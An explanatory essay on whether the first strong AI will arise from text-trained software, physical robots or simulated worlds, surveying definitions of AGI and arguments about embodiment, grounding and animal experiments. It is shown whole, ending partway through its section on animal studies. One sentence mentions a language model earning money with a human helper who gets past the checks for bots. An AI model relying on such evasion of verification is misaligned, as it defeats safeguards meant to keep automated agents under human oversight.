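# Where the first strong AI might emerge: laboratories, robots or simulated worlds

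## What counts as strong AI, and what counts as its birthplace?

Strong AI is a machine that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, remembering, learning and using language. Most researchers now call this goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They disagree about whether it already exists, and those who think it doesn't are divided over what kind of system will achieve it first. Some expect it to come from software that learns from recorded human data and digital tasks, others from robots that learn by acting in the physical world or from agents that learn inside simulated worlds.

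Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, weighed two of these options in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks retells the passage in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*. Turing's first option was to replace every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms". The computer would be too big to carry, so it would control the body from a distance. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which Turing thought would seriously endanger ordinary citizens, and even then it would have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical.

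He proposed instead to see what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, and he listed five fields for it:

- games, such as chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker
- the learning of languages
- translation
- cryptography
- mathematics

Turing doubted that the second field, learning a language, was feasible, because it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. Language models have since learned to converse without either. In a March 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges took one of these models, GPT-4.5, for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people, as Erika Johnson reports. However, the models learned from text written by people who could sense and move, so although Turing's forecast was wrong, he may have been right that language depends on these abilities for its origin.

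Two years after the report, Turing returned to the choice in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. One could start a machine on something abstract like chess, or buy it the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and wanted to try both. The same paper introduced the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing chose typed messages because he wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and his rules forbid the interrogator to demand practical demonstrations. People who define general intelligence today still disagree about that line.

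### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The older meaning of "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands, rather than just behaving as if it did. Searle thought this was false. In his best-known argument, he imagined a person who gives perfect answers in Chinese by following written rules for shuffling the characters, without understanding a word. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* follows this usage, applying "strong AI" to a conscious system and "AGI" to a capable one.

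Other writers have used "strong AI" for capability alone. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who in 2005 used the term for a system able to do "the tasks for which humans get paid". They put Searle's question aside because it gives engineers no test that a machine could fail. The capability sense is also better for asking where strong AI will first appear, because outsiders can check what a machine does, but nobody has an agreed way to check whether it understands in Searle's sense. A machine might also do everything a person can without having an inner life, or have some inner life and be fairly stupid.

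The term AGI is newer. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Gubrud's definition left open whether the operations included physical ones.

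### Do physical tasks count?

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit "no" in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard classification of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Ten components, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for 10% each, and 100% means AGI. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six of them as physical or sensory, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes. They left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not its actuators or sensors. Moving a virtual mouse pointer is about the closest thing to a motor task left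 in the tests.

The test still requires physical knowledge. One sample question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A machine has to know that the bottle breaks, but it doesn't need to have ever held one.

On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Neither lost points for lacking a body, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems of 2025 do not meet the definition, because it requires parity across the whole profile of abilities and theirs is uneven. The scores are more than a year old, and several generations of models have followed, but they do show that a machine can fall short of a definition that leaves out the body entirely.

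The framework from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind is harder to classify. It also has ten faculties and compares a system on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. One faculty, "generation", is the ability to produce outputs, including speech, text, motor movements and computer control. Burnell and colleagues expect that a serious weakness in any faculty would leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Whether software without limbs has such a weakness depends on which outputs the examiner tests.

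Other tests require a body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics and grease a car. It also describes the "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Nilsson's employment criterion belongs here too, since some paid jobs, such as plumbing and nursing, require physical work. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) acknowledges that a system could score 95% on a weighted cognitive battery and still lack motor control, a sense of touch and the ability to navigate a real place.

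The same machine can pass or fail depending on the definition, as public disagreements in 2026 showed. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that it does. To the objection that language models have no body, they replied that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. Hawking had the full use of his body until his early twenties, however, so his case is better evidence of what an intelligence needs to operate than of what it needs to develop. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.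 It lists proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test and a "robot student" test. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, a researcher named Walsh doubted that there would ever be a single test, given the word "general" in AGI.

An exchange on X in July 2026 between two machine-learning researchers, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Yann LeCun, is an example. Wilson, of New York University, has defended the possibility of generalist models in his research. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and left Meta to build a different kind of AI. LeCun (2026) ended his 4 July reply to Wilson with "The G in AGI is nonsense," after listing four machines that do not exist: a level 5 self-driving car, which can drive anywhere without a person; a car that learns to drive in a few hours of practice, as a teenager does; a household robot that can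 do what a ten-year-old does when first asked; and a robot nearly as smart as a house cat.

Every item on the list involves a body. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, software could score 100% even if none of the four machines existed, while under the coffee test their absence seems almost disqualifying. But LeCun also asks for more than physical ability. The teenager is on the list for learning quickly and the ten-year-old for managing an unfamiliar job at the first attempt, and a machine with excellent hands could still fall short on both. He had made a related complaint in a lecture that April, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), saying that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

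His closing line is a separate argument, which LeCun makes at length in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They write that people are not general, because evolution specialized us for survival in the physical world, and that we don't notice what we can't do. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other humans are so bad at it; an ordinary computer program beats him. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method works best on every possible problem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no real brain has enough of any of them. A different reply, from Wilson's research, is that the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, most of which are pure noise, while the problems people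 care about share a lot of structure that one learner can exploit.

Most of this dispute can be set aside when asking where strong AI will come from. "Matches people" is a usable standard whether or not human intelligence counts as "general". The disagreement over physical tasks still matters. Under the definition at the top of this section, strong AI has to match people at cognitive tasks, including reasoning about the physical world, but doesn't have to perform physical tasks such as making coffee.

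That choice does not rule out a need for embodiment (having a body, physical or virtual, through which to sense and act). The core argument for embodiment is that a machine might need years of handling objects before it could reason about them as well as a person does. The opposite choice would not make robots the birthplace by definition, since a robot that passed the coffee test might have learned nearly everything from video or in simulation.

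### Builders, routes and the word "emerge"

"It will come out of a laboratory" can mean two things. It can mean that an AI company or research institute will build the system, which is very likely on any view, because the same organisations build the chatbots, many of the robots and many of the simulators. Google DeepMind is a case in point. In July 2026 it released Gemini Robotics 2, a set of models that control a humanoid's whole body, and *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, one commentator's running estimate, entered the release as a milestone at 98%. The builder was a laboratory and the achievement belonged to a robot. The claim worth arguing about concerns what the system learns from, and there are three main candidates:

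- **The laboratory route:** software without a body reaches strong AI by training on recorded human data and on digital tasks, such as writing code or proving theorems.
- **The robot route:** the decisive learning comes from acting through a physical body.
- **The simulation route:** the decisive learning comes from acting in a simulated world, usually through a virtual body.

The word "decisive" matters because real systems mix their sources. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Engineers often build one by taking a model already trained on web text and pictures and training it further on robot recordings. A reasonable way to classify such a mixture is by the ingredient the system could not have done without. If removing the robot data would leave its general intelligence intact and take away only a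 physical skill such as folding towels, then the laboratory route produced the strong AI and the robot is an application of it. If reasoning and planning would also fall below human level, the robot route has the better claim. Researchers cannot run that comparison on a system that does not yet exist, but they can run smaller versions of it on today's systems.

"Emerge" is just as ambiguous. Strong AI could emerge where it trains, where it first shows what it can do, or where people first put it to use. An agent might acquire its abilities in a simulated world, show them in a robotics hall and go to work in a warehouse, and three observers could then name three birthplaces. These places already differ for software. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations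 of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, which the AGI Society relays, an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the Society published its comparison on 10 September. The public could use Astra but not the stronger model. Strong AI might likewise exist inside a company for some time before anyone outside sees it. The three routes concern where strong AI trains, while the other two meanings mostly affect when the rest of the world finds out.

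### How these systems learn

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes such models as systems that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from what came before. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network is given a stretch of recorded text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The network learns grammar and geography without being explicitly taught them,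 because they help it predict the next token. Most current models also train on images and other data.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In Turing's 1950 description, which still applies, the builder arranges the machine so that a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. Turing also saw a drawback: the information conveyed by a teacher who can only reward and punish cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He pictured a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and receives a blow for every wrong guess. This limit is one reason developers of language models usually pretrain first and reinforce afterwards. Pretraining efficiently gives the model most of its knowledge, and rewards then teach it to use that knowledge well, for instance by writing code that passes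 its tests. A robot or a simulated agent can learn in the same way, with a reward for staying upright or for reaching a door.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how an agent can use one to choose what to do. The agent predicts the outcomes of several possible actions, takes the one with the best predicted result, observes what happens and repeats the process. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun regards large language models as a dead end and is building world models at his company AMI. According to *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI?*, a summary of one of his talks, part of his reasoning is that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially and only one is correct, so a model that predicts token by token is almost always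 wrong. This objection is weak for text, because the model spreads its probability over many acceptable continuations and doesn't have to find a single right one. It is stronger for video, where no one could predict every leaf on a tree. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description of the scene that omits such details.

A simulator is a program that computes what would happen in a world, usually from rules that people have written down. A physics simulator for robots tracks the position and speed of every part, works out which surfaces touch, applies gravity and friction, and moves the clock forward by a few thousandths of a second. Thousands of copies of an agent can practise there at once, faster than real time, and fall over without breaking anything. The loss of performance when engineers move a skill from the simulator to a physical machine is called the sim-to-real gap. It arises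 because real motors respond late, real cameras blur, and cloth and cables bend in ways the program only approximates. The agent may also have come to rely on a flaw in the simulation, such as a floor with slightly too much grip. Engineers can narrow the gap by measuring the real machine more carefully, or by varying friction, weights and delays at random during training, so that the agent meets the real world as one more variation.

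## Why might intelligence need a body?

People who say that intelligence needs a body can mean quite different things, and they often defend one version with arguments that support only another. Four versions are worth separating, from strongest to weakest:

- **Necessary in principle:** nothing without a body could ever match human intelligence, however much data it had.
- **Necessary in practice:** such a machine is possible, but nobody could realistically train it without letting it act in the world.
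- **Helpful:** a body makes learning faster or easier, but other methods would also work.
- **Necessary only for physical tasks:** a machine needs a body to make coffee, but not to reason or plan.

If strong AI needed a body, either in principle or in practice, the laboratory route would not work. The arguments that a body is necessary in principle mostly fail, at least if the question is what a machine can do rather than whether it has a mind. The case that one is necessary in practice is better, but much of it supports only the need for some kind of interaction, which a simulated world or even an ordinary computer can also provide.

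### Necessary in principle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, summarizes his view: human intelligence is situated in the body, and treating the two as separate makes about as much sense as treating thought as separate from memory. Against the programs of his time, Dreyfus's argument ran roughly as follows:

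1. Intelligent behaviour depends on know-how, such as how to ride a bicycle or how close to stand to a stranger.
2. Nobody can write this know-how down completely as facts and rules.
3. A computer program has only the facts and rules that people write down for it.
4. So a computer program cannot be intelligent in the way that people are.

There is good evidence that the know-how is hard to write down. Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand in formal logic, held well over a million statements by 2004, but Goertzel judged it still far short of what a small child knows. It had 14 definitions of the word "in", and he thought none of them quite captured the meaning. The word "give" is just as hard to define. If Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has it, but if he gives her a cold, he may well still have it. A programmer who adds a rule for each case will always find more cases.

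The argument that intelligence needs a body is weak where it assumes that a program has only what people write down for it. A neural network learns from examples, so its builders don't have to state the rules, or even know them. Text also contains some know-how that its writers didn't intend to include. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) cites studies in which models trained only on text arranged colours and directions internally in much the same way as models also trained on images. He adds that engineers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt text-trained models to control a body, and suggests that the models' factual knowledge and know-how may not be very far apart.

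Some know-how, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, may never be written down. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that digital data need not be as coarse as text. By the sampling theorem, regular samples taken at more than twice a signal's highest frequency are enough to reconstruct the signal exactly. They also point out that human senses have limited resolution, and that pictures and sound can supply some of what words leave out. This answers the worry that a digital system can't represent the world finely enough, but it doesn't help with signals that have not been recorded, and hardly anyone has recorded what a plumber's fingers feel. Dreyfus was right about hand-written programs, but the part of his argument that still applies is practical. A machine has to learn its know-how from something, and existing recordings may not contain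 enough of it.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad was concerned with meaning rather than skill. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. You might just manage if you already knew another language and a good deal about the world, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts. But if Chinese were your first language, you would go forever from one meaningless string of characters to another. Harnad adds in a footnote that having the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

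He criticized the symbol system, a program that combines tokens by explicit rules based only on their shapes. He argued that links between symbols never give any of them a meaning, but the symbols in our heads do have meanings of their own, so thinking cannot consist of symbol manipulation alone. At least some symbols need grounding, a connection to the things in the world that they stand for.

Harnad and others later measured how many words must be learned without relying on definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) showed formally that nobody can learn an entire dictionary from its definitions alone, because the definitions are circular. But according to *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009), about 10% of the words are enough to define all the others. These words tend to be more concrete than the rest, and people learn them younger.

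In Harnad's proposed solution, words grounded in perception can give meaning to other words. A neural network learns from many labeled images of horses which features separate them from mules and stones. It learns "stripes" in the same way. The system can then define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and could recognize a zebra the first time it saw one. This example requires vision but not movement. Harnad expected movement to matter as much as the senses, but he left motor skills out of the article, so his argument supports giving an AI cameras more directly than it supports giving it a robot body.

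Harnad wrote that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for models of the mind, "not for AI in general". If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance engineers wanted, they would have no reason to demand more. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but his argument does not show that capability requires it in principle.

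Language models don't fit neatly into Harnad's scheme, because they are neural networks trained on symbols. He exempted neural networks from the problem as long as they don't try to be symbol systems, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also reads his argument as aimed only at symbolic AI. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad argues that ChatGPT does not understand, because it lacks direct grounding through senses and movement. He also admits that he is surprised by how much it can do, and suggests that regularities in language itself, which show up only in enormous amounts of text, partly make up for the lack of grounding. His 1990 footnote looks wrong as a forecast of performance, since models that start with no language have learned to converse from text, though he would say that they still haven't learned what the words mean.

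A body might not settle whether a machine has a mind of its own. John Searle, whose Chinese room argument Harnad built on, considered adding cameras and microphones to the room. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, on Searle's view, they supply "just more Chinese", meaning more strings of symbols for the person inside to shuffle. If Searle is right, a robot is no better placed than a chatbot to have a mind. Harnad disagrees. He argues that Searle could become the chatbot by carrying out its program by hand, but couldn't become a robot that way, because seeing and grasping are physical processes and not just computations.

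Many critics of language models argue, in Chalmers's summary, that genuine thought requires sensory capacities and language models lack them, so they don't genuinely think. To test whether thought requires senses, Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. Nothing obvious prevents it from judging that one plus one is two, and then proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The medieval philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a "floating man" created in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart, who would still be certain that he existed.

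Chalmers finds that the plausible theories of thought are too weak to rule out a pure thinker. Some concepts, such as "red" and probably "walking", do seem to depend on the senses, the environment or the body, but the evidence that every concept does, including "two" and "therefore", is poor. A pure thinker would have only a mathematical idea of space and a second-hand idea of colour, and it would not know how to ride a bicycle. If it could exchange text with people, it could think about particular things in the world, such as Barack Obama, because the name would reach it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

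Chalmers makes a good case that thought without senses is possible. He doesn't show how to produce such thought, and he thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop the ability to think. A mind can be possible even if it would have had no way to learn what it knows. So thought probably doesn't require senses in principle, but his argument leaves open whether a mind needs them in practice.

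### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding but argue that grounding doesn't require a body. They define an agent as anything that continuously senses and acts in an environment, which can be digital. By embodiment they mean spatial presence in the physical world, a narrower definition than the one that includes virtual bodies. They define intelligence by four properties drawn from five published definitions, and argue that software could have all four.

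An intelligent agent needs motivation, because it can't pursue a goal unless it values some situations over others. Manipulating symbols doesn't create those values, so they have to come from something else. Some biologists and neuroscientists think only a living body can supply them, through the need to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is simply a very hard, long-running goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently rich digital environment could also supply these values.

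A recent paper in the journal *Neuron* puts more weight on the body's needs but reaches a similar conclusion. The neuroscientist Akila Kadambi and colleagues argue that AI lacks "internal embodiment", the bodily signals that help people make decisions and judge risks, McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*. An animal has to keep its internal state stable, which restrains its behaviour, while today's AI systems have no such built-in restraint. However, the team doesn't think AI has to copy human biology. It could simulate the regulatory role of those signals, and a program can represent a need to conserve energy as a number.

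Ma and Narayanan think that prediction requires neither grounding nor a body. Their evidence is that language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test.

Understanding causes is harder, because an agent that only watches can mistake a coincidence for a cause. It has to act, see what changes and revise its beliefs. Ma and Narayanan argue that the environment must respond consistently but doesn't have to be physical. They point to language models that improved when engineers let them use software tools. This is convincing up to a point, but a program that edits files mostly learns what causes what inside a computer, and it might still not understand why a shelf collapses.

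The last property is learning from experience, which requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a method for reaching more of the good ones. Reinforcement learning provides the method, and programs without bodies have used it to become better than any human at chess and Go. Those games also make it clear which outcomes are good, unlike most situations in life.

If intelligence consists only of these four properties, it requires grounding but not a body. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could give other results. The most important omission from the four properties is physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects behave. They reply that an agent living in a digital environment can be intelligent without it, but this doesn't apply to strong AI, which has to match people at reasoning about the physical world. They also reply that a system could learn physical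 intuition from images and sound, but concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" to acquire it.

Their larger concession is that artificial intelligence "will likely arise *first* from embodiment", because a consistent simulated environment is so complex to create. So two of the clearest opponents of the view that intelligence needs a body in principle still expect the first artificial intelligence to have one. Their reason applies best to worlds that engineers would have to build from scratch. It is weaker for digital environments that already exist, such as the internet, where their own example of a bodiless intelligence operates. That example is a language model that earns money by selling code fixes and small programs, with a human helper who transfers the money and gets past the checks for bots.

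### Necessary in practice

The simplest argument for a body starts from the minds we know:

1. Every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body.
2. A feature that all the examples share is probably necessary.
3. So general intelligence probably needs a body.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, offers the hypothesis that a body is necessary for intelligence but perhaps not sufficient. It also points to the continuity between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and that of humans, which suggests that human intelligence grew out of abilities for getting around in the world.

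All known intelligent animals have bodies, but they also have cells, eat food and descend from a common ancestor, and few people think that an intelligent machine needs any of those. Similarly, every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping theirs. Ma and Narayanan make the same point about organisms. The argument also counts only agreed examples of general intelligence, and people who already credit language models with it would say that there is now a counterexample. Fellous and colleagues allow that language models may be showing "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. Existing minds do show that learning through a body works, and nobody can yet say that about the alternatives with the same confidence.

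The argument also depends on what counts as a body. The definition in *NeuroAI and Beyond* includes simulated systems that sense and act on their surroundings, so its hypothesis is compatible with the simulation route. In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) also argue from existing minds, but they use a much broader definition. They count anything that can perceive, influence and learn from its environment as embodied, including an intelligent router in a telephone network. By that standard, software that browses the web and learns from the results would have a body. Widening the definition makes it easier to believe that intelligence needs a body, but it also makes that claim less relevant to robots.

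Rodney Brooks wanted physical machines. His paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) starts from the observation that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A machine that senses the world often enough therefore has little need for an internal model, which would leave things out and go stale. Brooks concluded that an intelligent system must connect to the world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output would not be enough.

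Brooks was reacting to robots such as Shakey, built in the late 1960s. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) recounts how these machines sensed their surroundings, built a model, made a plan inside the model and only then moved. They were very slow, even in rooms that engineers had arranged for them and where almost nothing else moved.

Brooks built his own robots in layers, each of which connected sensing directly to action. In a robot called Allen, the bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder. The robot added up the pushes and moved in the resulting direction, and a separate reflex stopped it if something was right in front. The next layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds and added that to the pushes, so Allen wandered without bumping into things. A third layer headed for distant places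 and overrode the random wandering. Allen had no central plan. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that each ran on a single 256-gate chip, would chase a moving object but stay slightly back from it. Nobody had programmed that behaviour directly; it arose because one layer drew the car towards the object and another stopped it before it hit.

Brooks argued that AI should start with moving around and reacting, because these abilities took so long to evolve. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and mammals 250 million years ago, while humans have had agriculture for only 19,000 years and writing for less than 5,000. He inferred that language and reason are "rather simple" once an animal can move around and react. He acknowledged that symbols might instead have been the key invention, in which case AI could start with them, but he replied that robots based on symbols had so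 far performed worse than his.

Brooks was right that moving and sensing are hard. Computers beat the world's best chess players decades ago, while the household robot on LeCun's list still does not exist. But chess programs and language models arrived before good robots, which counts against his claim that reason is simple only after a machine has learned to get around. The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to when engineers can build it.

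The philosopher David Kirsh questioned how far the layers could go. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no concepts, by which he meant the ability to recognize a property that different things share and to consider what else might have it. A jigsaw puzzle is an example, because the pieces on the table provide everything you need for the next move. But this works only if the senses can pick up enough clues at the time. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity where they usually can't:

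- predicting what other agents will do
- preparing for things that are out of sight or in the future
- taking advice or following a recipe, which someone else wrote from another point of view
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activities, including much of language

Kirsh's example is making tea for guests. Pouring and stirring can run on reflexes like those of the robot Allen. Getting out enough cups, and stacking the tray so that it stays stable on the walk to the parlour, requires thinking about people and places that are not in view. A robot may do best to observe the present directly instead of modelling it, but it can't observe next week, so it needs a model to plan ahead. Kirsh's objection shows that a body with good reflexes is not enough for strong AI, though not that a body is unnecessary. The items on his list make up a large part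 of what strong AI has to do.

In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni agreed with Brooks that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Operating systems and databases are real environments too. A program working in one rarely has complete information about it, other users change things without warning, and deleting a file is irreversible. Etzioni's group at the University of Washington was developing a "softbot", or software robot, for the operating system UNIX. This work led them to problems such as planning with incomplete information and alternating between planning and acting. Softbot experiments were also cheaper than robot experiments and required no mechanical repairs.

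Brooks's slogan applies to such an agent, which can list the files in a folder instead of relying on an old copy of the list. So the argument for staying in contact with the world supports interaction in general, and supports physical bodies only where the knowledge itself is physical. Etzioni was writing about how to do research, though. A softbot that manages files very well could still be very bad at predicting what happens to a dropped cup.

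### Helpful

Goertzel thinks a body is valuable but not necessary. A machine with a body can connect "apple" to how apples look, taste and roll, and can learn "in" from thousands of examples instead of 14 definitions. He also thinks a body trains more general abilities. People reason about abstract relations partly through spatial ones, so a mind that has practised with objects starts with an advantage. Steering a body towards a goal is practice in planning, and keeping track of its limbs prepares a mind to keep track of its own thoughts. A body teaches all of these skills together, though other methods could teach each one.

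The "post-embodied" system of Goertzel's title would have a body but would also learn from conversation and stored knowledge. A person might tell it that if X gives Y to Z, then Z has Y, and let it learn from experience that X no longer has Y if Y is a ball, but may still have it if Y is a cold. This is easier than discovering the whole pattern alone. Goertzel recommended simulated worlds for part of the training, with real-world data to make up for their simplicity. He also thought that robotics had concentrated on the wrong senses, and would have preferred a robot with skin all over to one with a camera and a few bump sensors.

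Goertzel was more pessimistic about learning without a body than later events justified. He suspected that teaching a system by conversation alone would be "very, very painfully slow". He thought general text was little better, because a program needed common sense to understand the text and needed to understand the text to get common sense. Pretraining got around this circularity by letting a model learn both gradually and together, from far more text than Goertzel's system could have used. He may still be right that a body helps, but another source of learning could be more useful overall if it is easier to obtain and more plentiful, so his claim doesn't settle which route will lead to strong AI first.

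### Necessary for physical tasks, and for convincing people

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI requires a body and, separately, that only success in the physical world will convince people that AGI has been achieved. Their simplest reason for thinking AGI requires a body is that people want it largely for general-purpose robots, which have to deal with the physical world. This reason supports only the weakest claim, that physical tasks need a body.

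They also argue that even abstract planning has to respect physical limits. You can't plan a route for a large robot, for example, without considering the height of the ceiling and how much weight the floor can bear. This shows that a planner needs physical knowledge, but a human architect usually gets that knowledge from drawings and tables. Another of their arguments is that language only describes reality and leaves a lot out. Knowing whether a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on other people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without ill effects. Someone had to eat those bananas, but a machine can rely on their experience, as other people do. The argument about language is stronger against systems that learn only from text than against those that also learn from video.

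An AI may also need a robot body to convince experts that it is AGI. There is no agreed test for AGI, so its arrival will be a matter of opinion among experts. Neither superhuman chess nor high scores in professional exams persuaded them. Tan and Jaiswal expect good results on written tests of common sense to persuade some people, but not enough. They predict that most discerning researchers will not be convinced until an AI system has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in uncontrolled, everyday conditions. Success in a simulation would not meet this standard, although their definition of embodiment includes virtual environments.

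The record since then is mixed. Some researchers and company heads declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, although no robot had demonstrated it, while LeCun's list of missing machines resembles the demonstration Tan and Jaiswal had in mind. Tan and Jaiswal may well be right about what would convince sceptics, but that concerns where strong AI is first demonstrated rather than where it is trained.

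## What do people and animals with limited senses or movement show?

If minds need a body in practice, animals and people who can sense or do much less than usual should think less well. Researchers have tested this by restricting what young animals can sense or do, and by studying people who were born blind or have never been able to walk. Most of these people think far better than the theory would suggest, although they all still have bodies.

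### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal must move itself to learn to use its eyes. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which they had kept in the dark until then. For three hours a day, one kitten in each pair wore a harness and walked around a post inside a striped drum. The other rode in a gondola on the far side of the post, and a linkage made the gondola copy the walker's movements. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walker controlled what it saw.

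Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a steep drop on the other. The walkers stepped down on the shallow side. The riders showed no sign of telling the two sides apart, and they did not stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the riders passed both tests.

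In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague covered kittens' eyes one at a time, so that each kitten walked with one eye open and rode with the other open. Each kitten later avoided the drop when it used its "walking" eye, but not when it used its "riding" eye. This ruled out the possibility that the riders had simply become timid or had learned not to react to what they saw, because such a kitten would have failed with both eyes.

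Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riders had been bored. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and others a go-cart that moved when they lifted their heads. Both groups passed the cliff test without having walked around by themselves (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020, *Where Is the Action in Perception?*). Walk's team concluded that paying attention was enough. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they may have learned from those movements instead.

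Alternatively, Held and Hein's riders may have seen normally but not yet connected what they saw to their leg movements. Their quick recovery fits this, since two days seems very short for learning to see from scratch. A modern version with mice also supports this explanation. Each pair of mice ran on trackballs in front of screens, and one mouse's running controlled what both of them saw. The other mouse's visual cortex did not develop its normal response to a mismatch between movement and view. According to *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, this response appeared only after the mice had experienced a normal link between movement and view. However, the second mouse could run one way while its screen moved another, so misleading feedback, rather than a lack of control, may explain the result.

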